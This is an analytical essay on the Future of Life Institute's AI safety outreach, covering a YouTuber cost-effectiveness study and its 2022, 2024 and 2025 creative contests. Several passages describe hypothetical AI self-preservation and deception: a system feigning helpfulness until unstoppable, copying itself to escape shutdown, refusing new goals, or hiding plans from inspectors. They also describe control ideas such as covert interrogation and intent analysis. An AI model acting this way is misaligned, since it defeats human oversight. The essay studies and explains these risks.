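Chen and Abramovitch tried to work out which AI safety videos are worth funding in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). Chen works on Manifund, a platform that had already funded several such projects, and Abramovitch did most of the analysis. They measured "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

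Dividing by the cost, including the value of unpaid time, gives QAVM per dollar. The first three terms simply estimate how many minutes people watched. Abramovitch used creators' own data where he could get them, and otherwise assumed that the average viewer watched a third of the video. The other three are judgements:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. The average person in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence or resources counts for more.
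- Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber.
- Qm is how far the message matches what the funder wants to say. It runs from 1, for a perfect match, to −1 for the exact opposite.

Abramovitch suggested that Qa might be as high as one billion for an audience of only the US president. On that scale, Reagan watching *WarGames* would count for ten times as much as 100 million average people watching it. That is extreme, but the film's history suggests it is not absurd.

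Miles's own channel shows how the formula works. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched it for 31.6 million minutes and that it had cost $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years). That is about 32 minutes per dollar. He gave Miles a combined quality factor of 12, because nearly everyone he asked had named Miles first and three people said they worked in AI safety because of the videos. The result is about 380 QAVM per dollar.

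Miles then replied with better data. His channel's total was 46 million minutes, and his appearances on the Computerphile channel had added an estimated 97 million. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include what Miles could have earned elsewhere.

| Figures for Miles | Minutes watched | Cost | QAVM per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
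| Original estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 380 |
| With his viewing data | 143.7 million | $1 million | 1,700 |
| With his viewing and grant data | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 5,700 |

The answer varies by a factor of 15 even if the quality scores are accepted. The highest figure is too generous because it counts Computerphile's viewers but not what Computerphile spent on the videos. Still, most of the time people spent watching Miles was on a channel he did not have to build, which is some evidence for the accelerator's approach.

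Chen and Abramovitch found that good AI safety channels produced about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. Channels that earned money from their content did best, as did well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes, while long podcasts and very short clips did worse. For comparison, they calculated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, promoting a video on YouTube about 8, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. Rational Animations, which makes polished cartoons, had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent $4.4 million.

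In the study, Abramovitch credited FLI's podcast with all 17 million views on FLI's YouTube channel, but the podcast itself had only one million. He put its cost at $500,000 and said that FLI had not yet answered his request for data. His figures placed the podcast fourth out of ten in one commenter's ranking by views per dollar, with about 35. With one million views, it would get about two and come ninth. If viewers watched between 12% and 33% of a 65-minute episode, FLI got roughly 16 to 43 minutes of viewing per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. Both the cost and the share watched are guesses, and the estimate leaves out people who listen outside YouTube, who may well be the majority.

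### Minutes watched and minds changed

Several commenters thought the study measured the wrong thing. Martin Percy noted that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or did anything differently, and argued that the study could therefore measure only cost and watch time. Lucia similarly said that the calculation measures consumption more than any change in the world, and recommended drawing up a theory of change.

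Minutes are a flawed measure even of attention. People probably learn more from their first minute on AI risk than from their hundredth. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long one, although the hour-long one would add up to more minutes. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute video, and that he would choose the hour if five or six million people watched it. Both may be right, since short clips are better for making people aware of a subject and long interviews are better for persuading someone to change career.

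Minutes watched can be a badly misleading measure of influence. *The Day After* cost some $7 million, and its 100 million viewers watched for about two hours each. That is around 1,700 minutes per dollar, or perhaps 500 in today's money. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses a figure of 120 unadjusted minutes per dollar to justify paying 20 new creators for three months, and calls this an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". *The Day After* got far more minutes per dollar, yet it had no measurable effect on opinions about nuclear policy.

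The study is still useful for choosing between two similar videos with the same purpose, since people have to watch a video to be persuaded by it, but it doesn't show whether either video is worth making. To find out, FLI would have to survey viewers about what they think. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that places articles about AI in newspapers, says it has done this kind of survey since it began. A few such surveys would cost only a small part of the accelerator's $100,000 a month.

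## The 2022 contest to imagine a good future with AGI

FLI's Worldbuilding Contest of 2022 asked people to create a detailed, hopeful account of the world in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. It was a cheap experiment, with a prize fund about equal to the monthly amount FLI later planned to pay online creators.

The Future of Life Institute complained that media depictions of the future were "overwhelmingly dystopian". It gave no figures, but the contest winners it later interviewed could name few exceptions, mainly the historian Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota* novels and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

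In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre compared society to a parent, who should imagine the accidents that could happen to a child but will overlook the child's opportunities by imagining nothing else. He also argued that people have come to treat technological progress as something that carries them along, when they could choose a goal and work towards it. Yelizarova, who worked on the contest with him, said that hopeful futures are harder to write than dystopias because the writer needs answers to unsolved problems.

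Worldbuilding usually serves a story. The world of *Star Wars* has its own politics, planets and rules, such as easy travel between stars, and an audience would notice if something from *Star Trek* turned up there. FLI wanted entrants to imagine an equally consistent future for the real world and to examine it for its own sake.

### What every world had to contain

FLI set these conditions:

- The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years.
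- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming the world sector by sector.
- The United States, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly as major players.
- The world has avoided major wars and other global disasters.
- The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

Entrants had to make their worlds plausible and consistent, but did not have to think them likely. Aguirre said FLI kept world politics close to the present so that entrants could focus on what AI would change.

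Each entry had four parts:

1. A timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one data point, such as a change in GDP, for every year. A complete timeline therefore had at least 48 events and 24 data points. FLI marked entries down if they covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified them if they covered fewer than ten.
2. Two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045.
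3. Answers to set questions, most of them in under 250 words.
4. An original piece of art, music, video or other non-text work, no more than five minutes long.

The Future of Life Institute listed 14 questions when it launched the contest. It asked how the world had kept AGI safe, how it had avoided an arms race, and whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest. Other questions covered the distribution of wealth, the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%, and which human rights people had gained or lost. Entrants also had to invent a social institution and a technology other than AI. One entry, *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), began its answer on safety with a "Global AGI safety project" built around principles from a 2021 book.

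The parts of an entry had to fit together, so a character in a story might use an institution from one of the answers. Aguirre thought this was the main advantage over discussing the future abstractly. A writer who puts a character into a self-driving car has to decide who owns it and whether it spies on a passenger who has been drinking, while a policy paper can mention such cars in passing.

### Entries, judging and prize money

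A total of 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries, entered by the deadline of 15 April 2022. The judges chose 20 finalists in May, and FLI published their worlds so that the public could comment. The judges then ranked the finalists with the comments in mind. FLI had planned to name the winners on 15 June, but *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced them on 1 July.

FLI advertised a prize fund of "up to $100,000" in some places and "$100,000+" in others, while *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), a press article about the finalists, gave a maximum of $140,000. The individual prizes add up to only $70,000. The totals differ because FLI doubled the prize for a team of five to encourage teamwork.

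| Prize | Number | Total if individuals won | Total if teams of five won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Second | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Third | 5 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Judges' discretion | Up to 5 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| All prizes | Up to 23 | $70,000 | $140,000 |

One person won the first prize, so if doubling was the limit, FLI paid out no more than $120,000.

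In 2023 Guillaume Riesen interviewed creators of the eight winning entries on *Imagine A World*, a podcast series from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI said it did not endorse any of their ideas. Three of the entries contain very different arguments about how AGI could go well.

### *To Light*: inspect the AI before releasing it

Mako Yass, a New Zealander with a background in programming and philosophy, won the first prize with *To Light*. By 2045 in the world he imagines, dove-shaped drones distribute a free, AI-designed pill that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. Everyone has an equal share of humanity's future resources, and some people have moved into space to build huge structures around the sun.

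The route to this world is the more serious part of the entry. As Yass explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*, he thinks that if developers keep training more powerful systems, one of them will quite abruptly start making its own plans and seeking power. If its goals are wrong, people will not get a second attempt. His solution goes like this:

1. Researchers learn to decode the format in which an AI system stores its knowledge.
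2. They use this to question the system without its realising, so that it answers as truthfully as it would answer itself.
3. Before releasing a new system, they ask what it expects to happen afterwards. One team reports that its system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years.
4. The shock leads to a global alliance, whose members work together in secure virtual spaces to build a safe AGI.

This test could miss some dangerous systems and still be useful, because one clear confession might frighten governments. But a reassuring answer would prove very little, because a system that expected an inspection might have hidden its plans. Yass himself thought the method might be very hard to apply to large language models, which in his view learn to lie before they learn to care what is true.

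The weakest assumption is that fear would produce cooperation. A government that learned a rival had nearly built something capable of ending humanity might propose an alliance, but it might also speed up its own programme. Yass relies partly on virtual reality to prevent this. By 2037 the average user spends almost 90% of waking hours in it, wearing a headset the size of ordinary glasses, and people in rival organisations meet so easily that an arms race becomes hard to sustain. This seems optimistic, since rivals can already talk to each other easily and still keep secrets.

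Two events reported in FLI's newsletter of 1 August 2026 partly test this assumption: a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and an appeal by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for the option of a slowdown. Nothing like Yass's alliance has followed so far. This suggests that one alarming event may not be enough to produce such an alliance, but it is not decisive, because an incident is less frightening than an AI system's own forecast of extinction.

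### *Core Central*: one AGI for the whole world

Seven researchers from the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) won a second prize with *Core Central*. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), which calls the entry "Meraki", describes a single AGI system with its hub in a supercomputer under Antarctica. The hub directs "cores" for continents, regions and subjects such as health, which are semi-independent because messages between cores take time. The team compared the arrangement to an octopus, which has part of its brain in its arms.

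The team wanted only one system because two AGIs with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity, with people caught in the middle. John Burden and Henry Shevlin discussed this danger in their *Imagine* interview with the Future of Life Institute.

The single system has two safeguards. One is "intent analysis", a way of finding out how an AI system plans to reach its goal. The team showed why it is needed with a story about an AI that removes unlicensed music from the internet, realises that people also have unlicensed music in their heads, and starts deleting their memories. Its goal of protecting musicians sounds harmless, so inspectors would have to see the planned steps to spot the problem. The other safeguard is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a UN agency in which about 10,000 people and parts of the AI system watch for rogue cores, which the hub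 would remove.

The team acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to do intent analysis reliably. But the plan's weakest assumption is that the system will be safe when people first switch it on. The agency can keep a safe system safe, but the team accepted that it cannot be responsible for making the system safe to begin with. If the hub started with slightly wrong goals, no rival AGI could oppose it, and every government would depend on it. An AI system also created the agency that is supposed to check it. A world with several AGIs might be less orderly, but a single mistake would not affect all of them.

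The political side has a similar problem. Countries join because the system raises living standards, and by 2043 they have all joined. In principle each has a choice, but a country that refused would fall further and further behind its neighbours. One team member admitted he was unsure how he felt about this part of the story. The timeline ends with the world about to vote on a single government, which is about as far as the rules allowed, since Aguirre had ruled out a world government.

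### *Hall of Mirrors*: keep AGI in quarantine

*Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third prize, imagines a world that makes almost no use of AGI. It was created by Matija Franklin, Bryce Hidysmith and Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their world, DeepMind has built the only AGI, called Siren, and keeps it isolated. Siren has composed music and written books on a few carefully chosen subjects. Even people who only listen to the music have to pass a screening and accept monitoring afterwards.

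Less general AI does everything else. It could replace nearly all office workers, but they keep their jobs and spend their time on office politics. Energy is practically free, travel is cheap, and medicine and therapy have improved. But most people owe more than they own, and AI has split them into media bubbles whose members cannot agree on basic facts. Kidnapping gangs keep some of the best records of who is rich. In his *Imagine* interview with the Future of Life Institute, Vassar guessed that hundreds of millions of people would live in pornographic virtual worlds under the effective control of AI. Entries were supposed to be "not dystopian", a requirement the judges probably applied loosely.

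Quarantining AGI keeps this world safe, and Vassar thinks it is necessary. He estimates that people would need thousands of years' worth of progress in philosophy before they could safely release an AGI, and that they cannot make that much progress in 20 years. He does not expect the quarantine to last forever. He described his world as very unstable because it contains even one AGI, and thought such a society was more than 70% likely to collapse well before 2045.

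The story's weakest assumption is that nobody else builds an AGI. Most people in the story cannot tell AGI from ordinary AI, so it gets almost no funding outside DeepMind. In reality, several companies are openly competing to build it, and careful isolation at one of them would not restrain the others.

All three worlds rely on a single AGI, although FLI's questions explicitly allowed for many. Assuming only one makes safety a much easier problem. None explains how people would stay safe if several companies and countries had similar systems and each feared falling behind, which is closer to the situation in 2026.

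Another winning entry deals with that problem more directly. In *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner summarised his own world, in which governments first become better at making decisions. They use prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen, and liquid democracy, where voters can lend their votes to someone they trust. Countries that adopt these reforms grow faster, so others copy them, and the better-run countries then agree on a plan for safe AI. However, constitutional reform is usually slow, and this plan works only if the reforms spread faster than AI improves.

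### Do the rules assume the hard part?

Some readers of FLI's launch announcement objected that no realistic story could satisfy the rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by changes too large for anything like today's balance of power to survive. To that reader, a world with the same three great powers after five years of AGI seemed impossible. Another worried that such stories would teach people wrong assumptions about AGI.

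One of the organisers replied that FLI wanted a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting". FLI had changed one big thing, AI, and kept much of the rest of the world similar so that people could think about it. The organiser also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a probability of about 20% that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take more than five years. By this estimate, the future described in the rules was unlikely but not absurd.

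Another commenter defended the rules by supposing that AI speeds up economic growth gradually, so that the economy doubles in eight years (about 9% growth a year) and then doubles again in two. If "AGI" refers to the AI that exists halfway through the first doubling, at least six years remain before growth becomes explosive (four from the first doubling and two from the second), which is enough for the contest's scenario. But the argument depends on a fairly weak definition of AGI. Yelizarova had defined it as AI at least as good as a human at every task, and it is harder to believe that such systems could exist for five years without disrupting world politics. A critic replied that even this slower acceleration would cause major disruption.

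A deeper objection is that entrants had to assume that AGI had arrived and there had been no catastrophe, when the important question is how to get that result. FLI responded three weeks into the contest by adding a note to its announcement. It explained that it had set these assumptions to make entrants work out how the world had avoided wars, catastrophes and upsets of power. Aguirre likewise called explaining this "part of the job".

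This answer is reasonable, but the contest's format did not support it very well. The set answers could run to about 3,750 words, of which fewer than 250 were for the question of how AGI had stayed safe. Counting their stories, entrants could write more than that about how AI had transformed tourism or another sector of their choice. The stories also had to take place in 2045, after the most dangerous years. So it is unsurprising that the winning worlds give more detail about institutions and inventions than about reasons to believe the AI would be safe. *To Light* covers how to detect a dangerous system in much more depth than how the alliance builds a safe one.

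Vassar criticised his own story in similar terms. He said it was "extremely contrived" that AGI develops even as fast as it does in *Hall of Mirrors* and people still handle it carefully enough to have a real chance of survival. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would come much more slowly. AI has advanced very quickly since he said this, so his reason for expecting survival now looks weaker.

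Yelizarova defended the contest by saying that FLI was not promoting utopia but showing futures that are not dystopian, "so people have something to work toward". This is a good answer to the complaint that the worlds are improbable, since a goal can be useful even if people are unlikely to reach it. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that success is assumed, because a picture of a pleasant 2045 gives little guidance unless it also shows how to get there.

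There is some evidence that the exercise helped participants. Before he entered, Yass could see no solution to the geopolitical problem. He came away with one, though he stressed that it might not work. He had entered mainly because he saw other people arguing that the rules were impossible to satisfy. Lara Mani, who brought the *Core Central* team together, studies how to communicate the risk of global catastrophe. She said it was one of the first times that some of the team, herself included, had tried to think optimistically about the future, and that they held back for much of the process. These are winners' recollections in a series that FLI produced, so they are probably more favourable than the average entrant's would be.

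### From the contest to Hollywood and a course

FLI wanted the worlds to reach people who would not read a 24-year timeline. When it launched the contest, it was considering whether to work with screenwriters on fiction based on the winning entries, or to publish some of the stories in major outlets. In *Imagine A World*, it offered scientific help to storytellers and invited them to collaborate with the winning teams.

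It is unclear how many people listened to the series. On the podcast-hosting site Zencastr, the episodes on *To Light*, *Core Central* and *Hall of Mirrors* had 78, 33 and 31 plays. An episode about *Digital Nations*, by a team based in Kenya, had 211 plays on the Future of Life Institute's main podcast feed. These counts may leave out most listeners, since FLI also released the series on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, but nothing suggests that it reached a mass audience.

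FLI also approached Hollywood directly. On 8 June 2022 Aguirre and Javorsky attended a panel called "From Slaughterbots to Utopias". Its host, Hollywood, Health & Society, was also running a scriptwriting contest called "Blue Sky" with FLI and the Writers Guild of America East. Jones presented it as a follow-up to the worldbuilding contest. Writers had to submit the first episode of a television series set in a future that most people would like to live in, and explain along the way how the world had got there. This seems a better format for FLI's purpose, because a script can put the dangerous years into the plot and a producer could film it.

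Fortune (2026) reported that Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, was tired of films like *Terminator* and had launched a $3.5 million prize for hopeful science fiction, with Google among its backers. The fund is 25 times the most that FLI could have paid in 2022. Entrants submit a three-minute trailer or short film. Five finalists each receive $100,000, and the winner gets another $2.5 million towards making a film. Google has a commercial interest in people feeling hopeful about AI, and three minutes leave little room to explain how the world avoided disaster. FLI required its entrants to attempt that explanation, and its contests in 2024 and 2025 were about the dangers of superintelligence.

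FLI has continued to support worldbuilding as a way of teaching. The Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* introduces a free online course that the non-profit created with FLI and launched in 2025. Aguirre and Ada Palmer, whose novels had inspired Yass, are among the guest lecturers. A course may suit worldbuilding better than a podcast does, because the people who built a world themselves seem to have gained the most from the contest.

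### Ideas for policy

FLI had good reason to hope that the contest would produce policy ideas. In 2019 it had brought together 40 to 50 people at the Augmented Intelligence Summit to explore a future world with similar ground rules. They came up with the idea of AI assistants that have a fiduciary duty to their users. Such an assistant would have to act only in its user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client, and could not secretly work for the company that made it. Aguirre said that the idea had led to two published papers and that FLI was considering new initiatives based on it. He doubted that he and his colleagues would have thought of it otherwise.

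FLI does not seem to have credited the 2022 contest with producing a comparable idea, let alone one that a government adopted. Some of the entrants' proposals resemble ideas that researchers and officials were already discussing, such as inspecting AI systems before release, so even if an entry had influenced a later policy, the connection would be difficult to trace.

Mani described a more general obstacle. Before COVID-19, many organisations ran pandemic simulation exercises and produced long lists of recommendations, which governments quite often did not adopt. Those exercises concerned a familiar danger, and their recommendations were meant for policymakers from the start. The ideas in a contest entry about 2045 are harder to turn into policy, and probably need someone whose job is to pick out the best proposals and take them to officials. FLI's policy team could have done this, and it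 would have taken little work to publish a short list of the proposals FLI considered worth pursuing.

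## The 2024 and 2025 contests on the dangers of superintelligence

In 2024, two years after it paid people to imagine a good future with AGI, FLI ran Superintelligence Imagined, a contest to explain how superintelligence might threaten humanity. For the 2025 contest, Keep the Future Human, FLI asked entrants to spread one particular plan for preventing that threat. The first contest produced a film with more than a million views. The second drew more entries and gave more prizes, but there is little sign yet of how many people have seen the results.

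### One question, in any medium

Entrants in 2024 had to help an audience of their choice answer a single question: "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" They had three months, from 31 May to 31 August, and could use any medium as long as the result was available online. The Future of Life Institute gave the judges three criteria:

1. how effectively the work conveys the risks of superintelligence to its intended audience
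2. scientific accuracy and plausibility
3. accessibility and portability, meaning how easily a large population could enjoy it in different settings

The first criterion counted most, and FLI warned that entries that did badly on it were very unlikely to succeed. FLI wanted accuracy partly because an unrealistic threat is unlikely to make an audience take the issue seriously.

Nine judges scored more than 180 entries. Only one judge, Ben Cumming, worked for FLI. The others included the head of compliance for Google's hardware division, a strategist who had handled the media for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, and an Oxford doctoral student who had founded an activist art collective. Going by their biographies, the judges knew more about communication and ethics than about training neural networks, so they were probably better at assessing a work's clarity than its accuracy.

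The Future of Life Institute (2024) announced the contest with $50,000 in prize money, which it planned to split between five winners. It then added a $20,000 grand prize for Suzy Shepherd's film *Writing Doom*, bringing the total to $70,000. About one entry in 30 won money. FLI also featured seven runners-up on its website.

### *Writing Doom*

Shepherd is a British film-maker who specialises in short documentaries. According to Shortverse's *Suzy Shepherd*, she has made films for the University of Oxford, the BBC and the World Health Organization. *Writing Doom* is a 27-minute comedy about the writers of a serious television drama in which British intelligence officers deal with new technologies. The network's executives want artificial superintelligence to be the villain of the sixth season. A newcomer to the team, who is doing a PhD in machine learning and writes fan fiction about the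 show, has to explain to his colleagues what that would mean.

This is a clever premise for an educational film. The writers need to understand the threat to do their jobs, so they naturally ask basic questions, and they are sceptical for the same reasons as many viewers. Most of the film is objections and replies.

| Objection | Reply in the film |
|---|---|
| A machine cannot want anything | A chess program acts as if it wants to win. A far more capable one might seize the world's computers and electricity to get better at chess, and millions would starve |
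| It would know what we meant | We know our genes "meant" us to have babies, and we invented condoms anyway |
| We would notice and switch it off | It would act helpful until it was too powerful to stop |
| We could keep it offline | It could talk its guards round, as Einstein might if Neanderthals had locked him up. In any case, companies are already connecting their models to the internet |
| How would it kill us? | Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but it will certainly beat an amateur |

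The writers also discuss the "drives" that Steve Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to share. FLI gave Omohundro its award less than two months after the film came out.

The best analogy in the film is about a five-year-old who inherits a multi-billion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Every candidate is smarter than the child and knows the child is watching, so a trial period reveals very little. The child may even prefer a crook who would allow ice cream for dinner to an honest adult who would forbid it. This explains a difficulty with training AI systems by rewarding behaviour that people like. People may reward what pleases them over what is good for them, and they cannot easily tell a trustworthy system from one that is biding its time. Rohin Shah made the second point on FLI's podcast, but at much greater length and with some technical vocabulary.

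The writers then split into Team Human and Team ASI (artificial superintelligence) and take turns suggesting moves, hoping to find a plot in which humanity wins. Team Human asks the AI to accept a new goal, but it refuses, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people. Team Human tries to switch it off, but it has already copied itself. Shutting down every power grid on Earth would require everyone to cooperate against an invisible enemy. The team gives up and rings the producers, who tell them to drop the "super" and write a normal AI story. The writers decide to set the season in the present instead, with heroes who, much in line with FLI's own policy, try to stop the arms race and buy time for research and international agreements.

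The Stockfish comparison shows that people should not feel safe merely because nobody can describe the attack, but it does not show that the more intelligent side always wins or that an AI system would want to fight. Both sides in chess start with equal forces. A decent amateur can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen and rooks, and a new AI system would start without an army or a factory.

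Shepherd has one character call the arguments "really fuzzy", and acknowledges elsewhere that some of the best counterarguments are about whether people misunderstand how an AI system's goals form. But these remarks are brief, and the sceptics lose nearly every exchange.

The judges loved the film. Eddy Altmann, of the non-profit Creative Conscience, praised its balance of entertainment and information, and Sofia Pires, a brand strategist, called the script "amazing". Pluimers (2025) collected some of the film's YouTube comments in *Writing Doom*, a post on a programming blog. One commenter had worked on machine learning since long before the current boom and was delighted to see the arguments made with wit. Another recommended a well-known book on superintelligence. Pluimers chose comments he found interesting, so they may not be typical, but several of the commenters clearly knew the subject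 already, whereas Shepherd had meant the film for a broad audience. Pluimers admired the film and agreed that it might be sensible not to build superintelligent systems, but doubted that they would arrive in his lifetime.

In *Seat at the Table*, a forum post about her next film, Shepherd wrote that it is always hard to gauge a film's effect, especially on people who know little about AI. She has relied on anecdotes, and asks people to show her films to friends and report back. She also thinks AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating". Researchers had found a similar effect after *The Day After*, and FLI had made the same point when it launched its hopeful contest in 2022. But Shepherd says positive visions of the future do almost nothing for her, and she now wants to make preventing disaster look exciting.

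### Complaints about length

Another $10,000 prize went to *How AI threatens humanity, with Yoshua Bengio*, a video in which the YouTuber Dr Waku interviewed Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers. The judge Elise Racine called it clear and scientifically accurate, and thought Bengio gave it credibility. Altmann found it "incredibly detailed and informative" but thought a series of short videos would probably work much better. Dr Waku says Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition.

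*ZARA MARS*, a graphic novel, also won $10,000. In it, a captain returning from Mars in 2052 discusses the risks and benefits of superintelligence with her ship's superintelligent AI. Alexis Harrell, a judge who teaches AI governance, thought the book's predictions were relatively accurate and that readers would expect some sensationalism from a comic book. Pires could not always tell which character was speaking, and thought a broad audience would need explanations of protein folding and the Turing test. Both judges liked the creators' discussion guide for schools and universities.

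The judges repeatedly complained about length. Altmann struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated introduction to AI risk. Justin Liang, the judge from Google, marked down a 34-minute video for accessibility and thought 10 to 15 minutes would have been enough. FLI seems to have responded to these complaints, because the next year's rules set a limit of 20 minutes, which would have excluded the 27-minute *Writing Doom*. Viewers will evidently watch a film of that length if it is funny enough, so a limit on length may be a poor substitute for judging whether a work holds people's attention.

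### Aguirre's case against building AGI

Entrants in 2025 had to convey the ideas of *Keep the Future Human*, a long essay that Anthony Aguirre published on 5 March that year. As Aguirre explains in the *Executive summary*, he thinks that "human-level AI" is too vague a definition of AGI, and defines it as AI that combines three properties at or above the level of the most capable people:

- autonomy, or the ability to act independently
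- generality, or breadth of ability
- intelligence, or competence at mental tasks

An AI system with only one or two of these properties is much easier to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a brilliant chatbot that acts only on instructions is general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre calls systems like these "Tool AI" and believes they could provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and faster science. A system with all three properties could replace people outright. Companies and governments are racing to build one because they expect to gain power from it, but he argues they would lose power to it.

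He gives several reasons to expect this. A few companies could take over much of the economy, rival countries might go to war to stop each other from getting ahead, and an AI system that improved itself could escape control. Some of these dangers would remain even if developers learned to make AI reliably do what they want.

AI companies hope to use each generation of AI to control the next. Aguirre thinks this will fail, and in the full essay he explains why with an analogy. A fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its leaders already care about ferns.

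Aguirre proposes four measures to prevent AGI and superintelligence:

1. **Accounting.** Developers measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI models.
2. **Caps.** Governments set hard limits on this computing power, and manufacturers build controls into the chips to enforce them.
3. **Liability.** Developers of systems with all three properties must pay for any harm, even if they were not careless, and in some cases face personal criminal charges. If a system lacks one of the properties, its developer is liable only when at fault.
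4. **Tiered regulation.** The more dangerous a system could be, the more evidence of safety its developer must provide before building and releasing it.

The second measure is feasible because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. A chip could prove where it is by replying to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the sender. Chips could also require a regularly renewed licence, so that a regulator could stop a model by withholding the renewal.

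Aguirre accepts that a cap on computing power might not remain useful for very long. One study found that the computing power needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most advanced AI improved at the same rate, after five years developers could stay under the original cap and still build a system that would have needed almost 100 times as much computing power when the cap was set. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

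The politics are harder, because at least the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence and then agree on how to verify that nobody was cheating. *We must not build AI to replace humans*, on the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, describes all four measures as "politically feasible", which seems optimistic. Aguirre himself writes that the missing ingredient is political and social will. In a footnote he predicts that people will realise the danger only after a significant AI disaster or intense effort by education and advocacy groups, and the contest was part of that effort.

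### The 2025 rules

Entrants to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* had until 30 November 2025 to submit a digital work. FLI advised them to spend two to three hours reading the essay first, and required them to rate their use of AI from 0 (not even a spellchecker) to 10 (entirely AI-generated).

FLI put much more emphasis on distribution than it had in 2024. It invited entrants to submit a plan that named a specific audience, a publishing channel and a way to spend $500 on promotion. The plan was officially optional, but its strength counted towards the accessibility mark. This was sensible, since many people make a good video without thinking about who will watch it. Prize-winners with especially good plans could receive at least $500 to carry them out.

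As in 2024, entrants could not publish early. Winners had to release their work in the 48 hours before FLI announced the results, and FLI would disqualify anyone who published sooner. FLI presumably wanted the winning works to appear together and attract more attention. But the rule kept creators from learning from a public audience before the judges decided.

FLI also offered a $30 Amazon voucher to anyone who referred someone else who submitted a sincere entry. The Future of Life Institute (2025) advertised the offer on the EA Forum, where many readers already worry about AI. Vouchers are a cheap way to get more entries, but people tend to refer their friends, so many of the extra entrants probably came from the same circles.

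Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI judged the entries themselves, on engagement with the essay and the contest's goals, creative execution, and accessibility. The criteria no longer included scientific accuracy, as they had in 2024, so an entrant who repeated a mistake in the essay had no reason to expect a lower mark. Any credit for correcting a mistake depended on whether the essay's author welcomed the correction.

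The contest attracted more than 300 entries. The Future of Life Institute awarded over $100,000 in 24 prizes: five grand prizes, ten runner-up prizes and nine special prizes, although the rules had provided for at most five special prizes. One special prize went to *Popping the AI Barrier*, a set of online presentations whose chapter titles play on pop songs.

Three of the five grand prizes went to games, and the other two to an animated video and a short story. In 2024, the only two games on the results page received honourable mentions and no money. Games may have done better this time because the task changed. A film can explain a danger well, but Aguirre's essay is mostly about choices, which people can make for themselves in a game.

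### A board game and a short story

*The AI After Tomorrow*, by Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi, is a print-at-home board game for two players. The players work together to stop an AGI from becoming uncontrollable, and win if they find four "Solutions" before six "Consequences" occur. The game teaches that time is limited and that nobody can contain AGI alone.

But the two players want the same thing, which removes the hardest part of the problem. Aguirre argues that companies and countries keep racing because each fears what will happen if it alone stops. A more realistic game would let one player win by secretly continuing to build AGI, and would make both lose if they both tried it. The solutions in the game also work once the players find them, whereas Aguirre admits that a cap on computing power might soon stop working. Another grand-prize winner, Nick Shapiro's *The Choice Before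 Us*, covers the race better because the player runs an AI company and faces the pressure to keep going.

Another problem with all games about policy is that the designer has to decide what each choice does, and a player may easily mistake the designer's guess for a fact about the world. Liang noticed the effect of such decisions in *Ctrl+Cmd*, a 2024 runner-up in which the player runs a technology company. He enjoyed the game, but almost every technological advance seemed to make society worse off, and he could not work out why.

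*The Button*, by Vaibhav Jain, is a short story about a safety researcher at a leading AI company who is helping to build AGI and is "terrified of winning". The story shows how people can take part in a race they wish would stop, which the essay's discussion of incentives can only state. Readers may find it easier to care about a frightened employee than about a cap on computing power.

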